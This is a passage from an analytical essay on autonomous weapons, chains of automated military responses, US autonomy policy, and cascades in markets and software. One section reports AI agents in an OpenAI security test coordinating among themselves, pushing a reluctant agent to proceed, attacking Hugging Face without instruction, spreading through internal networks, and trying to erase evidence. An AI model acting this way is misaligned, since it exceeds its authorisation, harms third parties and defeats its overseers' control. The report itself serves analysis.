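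The paper also answers the objection that machines make fewer mistakes than tired people. It argues that the number of errors matters less than how many go unnoticed, and it cites the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham on military systems that are wrong as often as 10% of the time. In a 2024 investigation for *+972 Magazine*, Abraham quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed his account and said that its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers were right, their reviews would have been too short to catch most of the mistaken targets.

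A person who has time and accurate data from the machine can still get it wrong, so human review lowers the risk of a mistaken attack without removing it. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Forge's paper blames the ship's automated Aegis system for identifying the airliner as a fighter, but the US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while members of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first regarding the aircraft as a threat.

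### Bombs that reassign their own targets

In each of these cases, a single weapon system identified the target and fired. The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested weapons that share information and divide up targets after release, which is closer to what a swarm would do.

In the first test, in December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified small bombs. The bombs contacted each other by radio and detected a GPS jammer. Their software compared the jammer with priorities that people had loaded beforehand, ranked it below two other targets, and assigned the bombs to those instead. The new instructions never reached the bombs' navigation systems because somebody had installed the wrong software, so both bombs flew to a fail-safe point that the planners had chosen in advance. In later tests in 2021, bombs carried out their reassignments, and in the last of these tests a ground station also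 sent them new targets in flight.

The Air Force Research Laboratory stressed that the bombs could choose only from a preset list of targets and couldn't break the rules loaded into them. A commander can pass the first test without knowing which bomb will hit which target, but only if the list names particular targets and not just types of target.

The fail-safe point is encouraging because it shows that engineers can give a weapon somewhere harmless to go when a chain breaks. But it worked because the message was missing. If the bombs had received a wrong target that was on the list, they would not have diverted to the fail-safe point. A false threat report is the same kind of error, because the message arrives but its content is wrong.

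### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed public policy on these weapons. It sets a deliberately vague standard for human judgment and requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Weapons must also finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If they can't, they must end it or get input from an operator before continuing.

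Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

These rules have large gaps for distress signals. A weapon doesn't need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it attacks objects ("materiel") to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A similar exemption for weapons that protect crewed ships and bases covers only local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles has neither limit. An American drone that attacks whatever threatens a friendly AUV could therefore avoid the senior review, as long as an operator could stop it in time. Whether the exemption covers an attack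 on a crewed ship depends on how the Pentagon's lawyers read "materiel".

The exemption applies only if the supervision is real, so drones meant to operate out of contact, like the Little Dragons, shouldn't qualify. But the current edition, from 2023, has no specific rule for what a weapon must do when it loses contact. The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed. The current edition lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers are expected to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

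The directive also exempts mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that aren't weapons. CAPTOR would presumably be exempt as a mine, even though it releases a torpedo that finds its own target. In Johnson's chain, the reconnaissance AUV and relay buoy would be exempt too, and only the drone that attacks would clearly be covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis of how AI changes the meaning of an autonomous weapon, argues for treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon itself. The directive partly addresses this already, because it requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms or mission change substantially. But a programme manager who connects an approved drone to a new source of threat reports would have to recognise that as a substantial change.

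It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. As of March 2019, more than six years after the first edition, no weapon had needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon may have had no weapons of the relevant kind, or the exemptions may have covered those it had. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still discloses little about how it applies the directive.

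### Pressure to change the rules

The Pentagon hadn't revised the January 2023 text by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, set a 90-day deadline for an update and ordered a review every year. It calls for systems that respect the chain of command, but it also directs the services to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on September 3, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

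In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, and warned that an adversary might cause such an attack by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly. An adversary could do this by forging threat reports. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

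American military doctrine has begun to change as well. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this can be consistent with the chapter's account of future systems.

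The Pentagon's oversight capacity hasn't kept up with its plans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. Two weeks later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, published a review of how the Pentagon follows its principles for responsible AI. The division that oversees those principles had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

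The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An on-the-loop arrangement can't work without monitoring. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey is a weak guide to the rest.

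### Chinese and Russian policy

Johnson's drones are Chinese, so American rules wouldn't bind them, and China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. Its definition was very narrow, covering only weapons that, among other things, work without human intervention for their whole mission and that nobody has any means of stopping once they have started. A swarm with a recall command would probably fall outside that definition, even if it was too far away to receive the command. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and again defined the unacceptable ones narrowly.

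Russia has opposed new binding rules. Its diplomats accept that people should keep control of weapons, but say each state should decide how and the existing laws of war are enough. Neither government's public position covers what a drone should do when it receives a threat report and can't reach its commander. Both militaries may have strict internal orders on this, but an American officer in a crisis couldn't rely on that.

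### Whether an uncrewed vehicle can be defended by force

A distress signal can justify an attack only if the receiver may use force to protect the sender. Once a war has begun, this condition hardly matters, because an enemy warship is a lawful target whether or not it threatens anything. Johnson doesn't say whether China and the United States were already fighting when the carrier group appeared. If they weren't, the drones' attack would need a different justification, most obviously self-defence.

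American rules of engagement let a commander defend his unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. The response must be necessary and proportionate. An uncrewed vehicle is military property and arguably part of a unit, so a commander could probably use some force to stop an attack on it. Crippling a carrier with thousands of people aboard to save an uncrewed submersible would be much harder to justify. A carrier on patrol also hasn't shown hostile intent merely because an AUV has detected it.

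International law hasn't fully settled whether an attack on an uncrewed vessel can trigger the right of self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice didn't exclude that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough. But the vessel in that case, an American frigate, had a crew, so the court didn't have to decide whether an uncrewed one would count in the same way.

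Governments have usually shown restraint after losing uncrewed vehicles. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea in December 2016, Washington protested, and China returned it within days. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the United States didn't retaliate with force. It came closest to using force in 2019, after Iran shot down an RQ-4 surveillance drone. The Forge recounts that President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States carried out cyberattacks instead.

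These cases show what governments chose to do rather than what the law allowed, but they are still evidence against a rule of automatic retaliation. In 2019 the officials who thought a strike was justified had time to change their minds. A drone ordered to retaliate for any attack on a friendly vehicle would have fired before they could.

### The military case for delegation

The best argument for giving drones this authority is that an enemy can jam their communications. If a drone needs permission for every attack and must hold fire when it loses contact, jamming is enough to stop it from attacking. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of American plans for large numbers of cheap drones, concludes that the defence of Taiwan needs weapons that can finish a mission without communications.

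The pressure is strong in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times, and jamming threatens the links that most of them depend on. The Belfer Center study found that the drones had become less effective since late summer 2024 because of jamming and false GPS signals. One remedy was to go back to guiding drones by wire, which keeps a person in control. This works over a few tens of kilometres at most, too short a range for a drone to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

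The other remedy is software that guides the drone on its final approach. An operator picks a target on a screen, and the drone follows it by camera even if the link fails. In a 2025 study of Ukrainian autonomy for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. At the middle of each range, a unit would use fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven, so an army under pressure is likely to adopt the software.

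But in this arrangement, a person has already chosen the target when the link fails. The weapon passes the first test, and can pass the second if it only finishes the attack that the operator started. Bondar found that people still decided when to attack. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that jamming pushes armies to automate the last part of an attack, but much weaker evidence that they will let machines choose whom to attack after a distress call. That could change, since a pilot scheme can become routine in a few months of war. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead machines to completely replace humans in targeting.

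### Whether commanders would use such weapons

Commanders may be the main obstacle to delegation because they have to answer for what their weapons do. A drone that attacked the wrong ship could ruin the commander's plan and career. The Belfer Center study warns that without detailed plans for their use, autonomous weapons may sit idle because commanders and policymakers lack confidence in them. It estimated that fully autonomous weapons for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from maturity. It also predicts that American leaders would avoid them in a Chinese blockade, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can fully explain how the most advanced AI models reach their decisions. It predicts that autonomous systems in a blockade would do little more than gather intelligence or serve as smart mines.

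This reluctance is a safeguard, but it depends on commanders knowing how unpredictable a weapon is. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 missions. A commander who watches 100 missions has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake, but he will see the benefit of a higher hit rate within days. His confidence in the drone could therefore grow much faster than his knowledge of its most serious error.

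Commanders' reluctance to delegate also depends on having an alternative. In a blockade, with few shots fired and most radios working, a commander can keep close control of his drones without giving up much. During an invasion, when jamming has cut his links and the enemy is landing troops, the same caution might mean losing the drones before he can use them. Johnson sets his story in an invasion, where commanders would have the most reason to delegate and the least chance to correct a mistake.

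## When a chain of responses dies out and when it grows

The third claim is that automated responses will multiply, with a reproduction number (R) above one. A flash war depends on this, but Johnson's slower scenario doesn't.

### One link after another

A chain might have five links: an autonomous underwater vehicle reports a warship, a buoy relays the report, software forms a track, a rule creates a task, and a drone carries it out. If each link works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chain finishes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each link works only half the time, the chain finishes about 3% of the time.

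Long chains are therefore fragile, and one strict check makes them much less likely to finish. If the more reliable chain also needs approval from a commander who approves one task in ten, it finishes only 6% of the time. Even a chain that never fails produces only one attack.

### Branching

A cascade can produce more because one message can reach many receivers. Count the first response as one. It triggers R more on average, each of those triggers another R, and so on, which makes the expected total:

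1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If each response triggers an average of R further responses, the expected total, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + … When R is below one, the terms shrink and the sum is 1/(1 − R), which gives 2 responses at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. When R is above one, the terms grow, and the cascade may continue until no machines are left to respond.

It may also die out early by luck. Suppose that 80% of responses trigger two more and 20% trigger none, so that R is 1.6. Let q be the chance that a cascade starting from one response dies out. This happens if the response triggers nothing, or if it triggers two and the cascades from both die out:

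q = 0.2 + 0.8q²

Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied this type of problem in the 1870s to find out why surnames disappear. The equation has two solutions, 0.25 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability that a cascade dies out. Because a quarter of these cascades would die out, a navy that had got through one harmless incident couldn't conclude that its network was safe.

Small incidents are also a poor guide to how large cascades can get when R is below one. If each response triggers either two more or none and R is 0.9, 55% of cascades end with the first response, but a few very large ones bring the average to ten responses. Raising R to 0.95 doubles the average to 20, and peacetime exercises are unlikely to measure R precisely enough to distinguish the two values.

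A person who reviews responses and stops some of them lowers R in proportion. The table shows what happens when a reviewer stops half.

| R without review | Expected total | R with half stopped | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 1.6 | No limit | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 | No limit | 1.5 | No limit |

At R = 1.6, a cascade would probably grow, but even a fairly lax reviewer can make it certain to end, because stopping more than 37.5% of responses brings R below one. At R = 3, the reviewer would have to be stricter and stop more than two thirds of responses.

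R gives the number of responses but not their speed. At R = 1.6, the tenth round after the first response contains about 110 responses on average. That round comes after two hours if each round takes 12 minutes because a drone has to fly to its target, but after ten seconds if each round takes one second. Having a person read a report before approving an attack therefore also helps by making each round longer.

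### Two sides

When two forces, Blue and Red, oppose each other, whether a chain of responses grows depends on both sides' rules. If each Blue attack triggers two Red attacks on average, and each Red attack triggers 0.4 Blue attacks, then one Blue attack leads to an average of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 further Blue attacks. Because this is below one, an exchange that starts with one Blue attack dies out, after an average of five Blue attacks and ten Red ones.

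Suppose Blue's engineers make their drones slightly more responsive, and 0.4 becomes 0.6. The product rises to 1.2, and the exchange can grow without limit. Blue still answers fewer attacks than it suffers, so its engineers might think 0.6 is a cautious setting. They couldn't calculate the product without knowing Red's rule, which Red keeps secret.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes the same problem between two booksellers on Amazon, whose programs each set a price based on the other's. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist who followed the prices, worked out that one program charged about 0.998 times its rival's price and the other about 1.27 times, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. The price climbed until one of the sellers noticed, even though one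 program undercut the other every time.

Under the product rule, if either side's rate is zero, the product is zero. Either side can therefore end the exchange by not responding automatically, whatever the other has programmed.

This is less reliable if machines on the same side also set each other off, as they do in Johnson's story. Suppose each attack triggers an average of 0.6 responses from the enemy and 0.5 from the attacker's own side, whose drones treat a friendly attack as a reason to join in. The cascade then grows, because each attack leads to 1.1 more, even though the product of the two sides' rates against each other is only 0.36. If Red stopped responding, each initial attack by Blue would still lead to an average of two Blue attacks, including the first.

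### What the arithmetic leaves out

R wouldn't stay constant in a battle. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and a cascade would slow as it ran out of weapons. At R = 1.6, a cascade would use up 200 single-use drones during the tenth round. Distance would also slow it, because drones too far away to reach the fight couldn't respond.

The number of mistaken attacks also depends on the weapon's design, even when the faulty recognition software is the same. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a think-tank report by Paul Scharre, compares three weapons that attack radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, can search by itself for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one radar. A reusable drone with several missiles, which Scharre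 treats as hypothetical, could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

As with false threat reports, the arithmetic also depends on errors being independent, and they may not be when machines run the same software. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. People make plenty of mistakes, he notes, but rarely thousands of identical ones at once. If 50 drones mistake the same reflection for a missile, 50 attacks can begin in the same second. A low R would give no protection because there would be no cascade to interrupt.

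People's errors can also be correlated, which makes the table less reliable. A reviewer who stops every response in quiet months and none during a crisis could have the same average as one who always stops half. But during the crisis R would be 1.6, the same as with no review.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

If R depends on secret rules, stocks of weapons and the mood of reviewers, nobody can calculate it reliably beforehand. The American sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents come from the way a system fits together, and that better parts or more careful workers won't eliminate them. He thought the danger greatest in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another with little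 time to notice and correct a failure.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, which Scharre's report retells as a warning about weapons. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that helped cool the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that had been left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes, by which time a third of the water in the core had escaped.

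These operators were on the loop, with full authority to intervene, and for most of the accident they had minutes or hours to do it. But they lacked an accurate picture of the plant, and some of their corrections were mistaken. An officer watching two drone fleets exchange fire would have the same difficulty. To choose which machines to stop, he would need to know which attacks came first and which reports were false, and the machines supplying that information might be the ones at fault.

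Perrow's theory is hard to test. It predicts that such accidents are inevitable over a long enough period but not when they will happen, so a safe decade doesn't count against it. A rival school of researchers studies "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of aircraft carriers, who handle dangerous equipment for years with few serious accidents. They credit training, backup systems and a habit of reporting small errors. *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of software in military accidents, describes the debate between these two schools as the basis of existing research on the subject.

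The optimists' argument works well for a single navy, which can train its crews, test its software and punish people who hide mistakes. But a cascade between two navies runs through both navies' equipment, and no organisation manages the whole. Each side could be highly reliable by its own standards and still have a response rule whose multiplier, times its rival's, is more than one. In this respect, Perrow's theory fits opposing drone fleets better than it fits a power station.

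### The argument for a flash war

Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries have a reason to remove the delay that a human decision adds, because speed is an advantage in battle. In a political crisis, the two sides may deploy swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because waiting could mean losing the swarm. If the software counterattacks in response to a false sign, such as a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket's flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction, it starts the fighting.

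One false sign is enough to start the chain. The counterattack is a real attack, and the other swarm would be correct to identify it as one. Better sensors could prevent the first mistake but wouldn't stop the later responses, which would all be based on accurate information.

Altmann and Sauer add that neither side can test this interaction in advance. Blue can run its software against a simulated enemy, but not against Red's real code. They acknowledge that their argument applies only when both sides have such weapons. In the two-sided calculation, a force with no automatic weapons has a machine-speed response rate of zero.

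Whether a chain of responses grows depends largely on what the software does at the first sign of danger. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that a swarm might evade instead of shooting back. If both swarms always evaded, neither would fire, although an abrupt turn by one could still alarm the other. Counterattack becomes likely only if programmers expect the swarm to be destroyed before it can escape. That expectation may be reasonable for small, fragile drones within range of each other, but much less so for a warship with its own defences.

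Scharre made a similar argument in Foreign Policy (2018), pointing out that stock markets have devices that suspend trading when prices move too fast, while battlefields have nothing like them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green were more cautious in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019). They argue that the need to fight at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation, but also observe that past accidents have often increased tension between countries without leading to escalation. People made the decisions after those accidents, so the record is reassuring about how people respond but doesn't show what two swarms would do.

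People can also keep an exchange going for several rounds. The Forge describes how, on 10 February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange had at least four responses in a row, across both sides, and ended after Russia intervened. The Forge treats it as an example of uncontrolled escalation, which seems too strong for fighting that stopped within a day. The case does show that human decisions alone don't keep the response rate near zero. It also shows the value of slow rounds, which gave Russia time to step in.

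### The *Jarrett* and the *Missouri*

There is no known cascade between opposing automatic weapons against which to test the theory. The nearest case with real guns occurred in February 1991, when the automatic Phalanx gun on USS *Jarrett* fired at decoys that USS *Missouri* had released against an Iraqi missile. According to a later Pentagon account, the ships were two to three miles apart and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

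The false target spread from one ship to the other without any message passing between them, so inspecting their data links wouldn't have revealed the connection. Purely defensive acts can therefore be links in a chain. In Johnson's story, the American carrier also releases decoys before anything hits it.

The chain ended when the rounds hit the *Missouri*, because she had no system set to return fire automatically and her crew knew that the *Jarrett* was friendly. R was one for the decoys and zero for the bullets. Even if the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun had kept firing, it would have emptied a full magazine in about 20 seconds.

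The incident is excellent evidence that a single link in a chain of weapons responses can occur, but weak evidence that a cascade can. An enemy ship with automatic return fire might have fired back at the *Jarrett*, but navies have good reasons not to build such a system. A ship that fired back at every source of gunfire would endanger its own fleet.

### The Flash Crash

In the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the chain of responses grew, unlike in the Gulf incident. A joint report by US regulators, published that September, traced the crash to a single large sale. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

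High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, mostly to each other. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 9% at its lowest point that day.

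Selling spread from program to program because each one used the others' trades as information. The fund's program treated high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, but much of that volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly. As in the two-sided arithmetic, each side's output raised the other's, and neither company had designed the combination.

At 2:45, the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its price steadied and recovered, though some individual shares kept falling for several minutes and a few sold for a penny. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers with ending the crash, whereas *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says the crash exposed their limits. Both are right, but about different circuit breakers. The five-second pause worked, but the rules for halting the whole market never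 took effect because prices hadn't fallen far enough.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also calls high-frequency trading the primary driver of the crash. The regulators gave more weight to the fund's sale and said that the fast traders made the fall worse. Deception may also have contributed. US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his large orders mattered. A forged threat report would deceive drones in much the same way as a false order deceives trading programs.

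The 2010 Flash Crash is the closest of these cases in structure to a flash war, because rival owners had programmed machines to compete and the machines interacted too quickly for anyone to follow. But trading programs can repeat an action far more often than weapons can. A program can sell the same contract hundreds of times a minute, while a drone can hit a ship only once. Markets also had safeguards that two navies would lack. One exchange could pause trading in the contract for everybody, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No authority could pause both navies, and a torpedo strike can't be reversed.

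### The attack on Hugging Face

A recent case is closer to Johnson's first step, because messages led machines to take on new tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' computer security skills by running tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to.

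More than 50 agents had joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message, and the traffic peaked three days later, on 11 July. R can't be worked out from these figures. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from people adding machines. Many agents also had the same problem before they received any message. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some agents would probably have looked for a way to cheat even if they hadn't heard from the others.

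Messages still affected what agents did. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from each other and didn't consistently distrust each other's requests. One agent stopped because it recognised that the action it was considering was out of bounds, and another then posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. A machine's own decision to stop is a weak substitute for human review if a second machine can persuade it to continue. Agents also sometimes asked one another to hold off, and some complied while others ignored the requests.

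No person stopped the attack at its height. Activity fell on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended together. Agents kept breaking into more of OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to begin shutting down the tests. The next day, staff connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that agents had also tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions.

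This cascade only partly resembles one between weapons. The agents belonged to one company, and their target didn't attack back, so there was no two-sided exchange. An agent could also act many times using few resources and decide for itself whether to join, while a drone with a fixed rule can do neither. The closest similarity is the failure of supervision. The cascade took days, so speed can't explain why nobody interrupted it. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI's leaders had time to act but didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen agents leaving such messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what the messages meant.

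### Travel time and ammunition

Weapons travel more slowly than trades or messages, and this is the most serious objection to the idea of a flash war. A drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour needs 39 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. If every round of a cascade took that long, officers on both sides would have time to call their superiors, and perhaps each other. Both sides also have a limited number of weapons, and ships and aircraft usually have to return to port or base to reload.

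Whether travel time slows the chain depends on what triggers each response. If Red's drones respond when a weapon hits something, each round lasts at least as long as the flight. But if they respond when they detect a launch, the next round can begin while the first weapon is still on its way. If detecting a launch and replying to it took five seconds, ten rounds would be over in less than a minute, with almost every weapon still in the air. Officers could then use the rest of the 39 minutes to recall the drones, if the drones accept a recall order and the link works, but most missiles can't be recalled.

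Distances may also be short. If two swarms are watching each other across a kilometre of sea, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would take about three seconds to travel between them. Jamming and cyberattacks arrive almost instantly. They don't sink ships, but a fleet that suddenly loses its radar picture may take this as the start of an attack.

Ammunition sets a firmer limit, which guarantees that a cascade of physical weapons will end, usually after far fewer responses than the hundreds that an R of 1.6 would produce without that limit. A flash war that spreads across an ocean by itself is therefore very unlikely with current weapons. A short, violent exchange between swarms at close range is more plausible, though the evidence for it comes from markets and software tests, not from battles.

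A cascade that ends because the machines run out of weapons can still do serious damage. In Gady's scenario, two torpedoes are enough to wreck a carrier's propellers, and a cascade could stop after a handful of responses with a ship disabled and hundreds of sailors dead. Both governments would still have the rest of their forces.

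## How a rival state reads and answers an attack by machines

In Johnson's story, after torpedo drones cripple the *Ronald Reagan*, Washington knows what hit the ship but not whether anybody in China ordered the attack. The argument's fourth claim is that a government in this position will treat the machines' attack as an act of the rival state and retaliate in kind. Washington does this in the story by sending a bomber to Yulin. Whether a real government would do the same depends on what it thinks happened and what it has lost.

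### Order, malfunction or forgery

Washington could conclude that a Chinese commander ordered the attack, that the drones malfunctioned, or that somebody outside both governments forged the message that set them off.

An order to attack would justify the strongest response, because a commander who chose to attack one carrier may attack another. The United States would have reason to destroy the forces he would use and to make Beijing regret the first attack. A malfunction would justify much less, because bombing a naval base wouldn't fix the software. The fleet could shoot down any drones that were still attacking, and Washington could demand that China ground the rest, explain the fault and pay for the damage. If a third party forged the signal, an American strike on China might be what the forger wanted, and both governments would have an interest in finding the forger.

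*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, advised a fictional US president after a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was behind it. They considered it an act of war if China was responsible and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack and to tell an accident from a deliberate act.

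The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. A fleet could similarly move out of range and shoot down whatever was still approaching. Those steps would gain time, but in the exercise the participants learned who was responsible only after a week.

When governments can't tell whether an attack was ordered, they tend to assume it was. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's authorisation, killing its pilot. President Kennedy and his advisers took it for a deliberate escalation, though he held back from bombing the site that had fired the missile. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that language models playing national leaders make a similar mistake, treating a rival's accidents as aggression.

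None of the three explanations quite fits Johnson's story, in which the distress signal was genuine and the drones may have correctly followed a general rule that people had approved. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, so Beijing couldn't escape responsibility by showing that no officer had picked the target. It could at most argue that the attack didn't reveal what its leaders wanted.

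### Why "the machine did it" is hard to prove

Suppose Beijing truthfully says that nobody ordered the attack. It would still have to prove this, and a missing record proves little because an officer could have given the order by voice or deleted the record afterwards. The drones destroyed themselves in the attack, but a relay or another drone might hold a log of their messages. Handing over that log in the middle of a war would reveal how Chinese drones communicate and choose targets, and American analysts would still have to believe that nobody had edited it.

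Even a complete and honest log could show that the software selected the carrier without showing whether the software had failed or worked as designed. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, points out that the neural networks inside such weapons give little insight into why they reach a decision.

To recognise a fault, an observer also needs to know what normal behaviour looks like. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a wargame in which American and Chinese forces, both with large numbers of uncrewed vehicles, face each other in the South China Sea. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened it, argues that the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air don't fit such vehicles. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout, and others explicitly cover only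 craft with crews. If a Chinese drone boat turns sharply towards an American destroyer, the destroyer's captain has no agreed standard for judging whether the turn is a fault, a routine manoeuvre or the start of an attack.

A government that did order an attack would have every reason to blame its software. Suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance of a malfunction before Beijing says anything. If China would blame the software in either case, its statement adds no information, and the chance stays at 20%. If an honest government would always make the claim but only a quarter of deliberate attackers would, the chance of a malfunction rises to 50%:

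0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

The claim becomes more convincing if Beijing backs it by giving up something that a deliberate attacker would keep. If China grounded its drones during the invasion, and only 5% of deliberate attackers would do that, the chance of a malfunction would be about 83%. But an honest government might also refuse to ground its drones, because it needs them to win the war.

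Sacks suggests that a state could show its determination by openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation, so that it would fire without a human decision if the enemy crossed a set line. A state that has made this threat can't easily say afterwards that the machine acted alone. The threat works only if the enemy believes that the state accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

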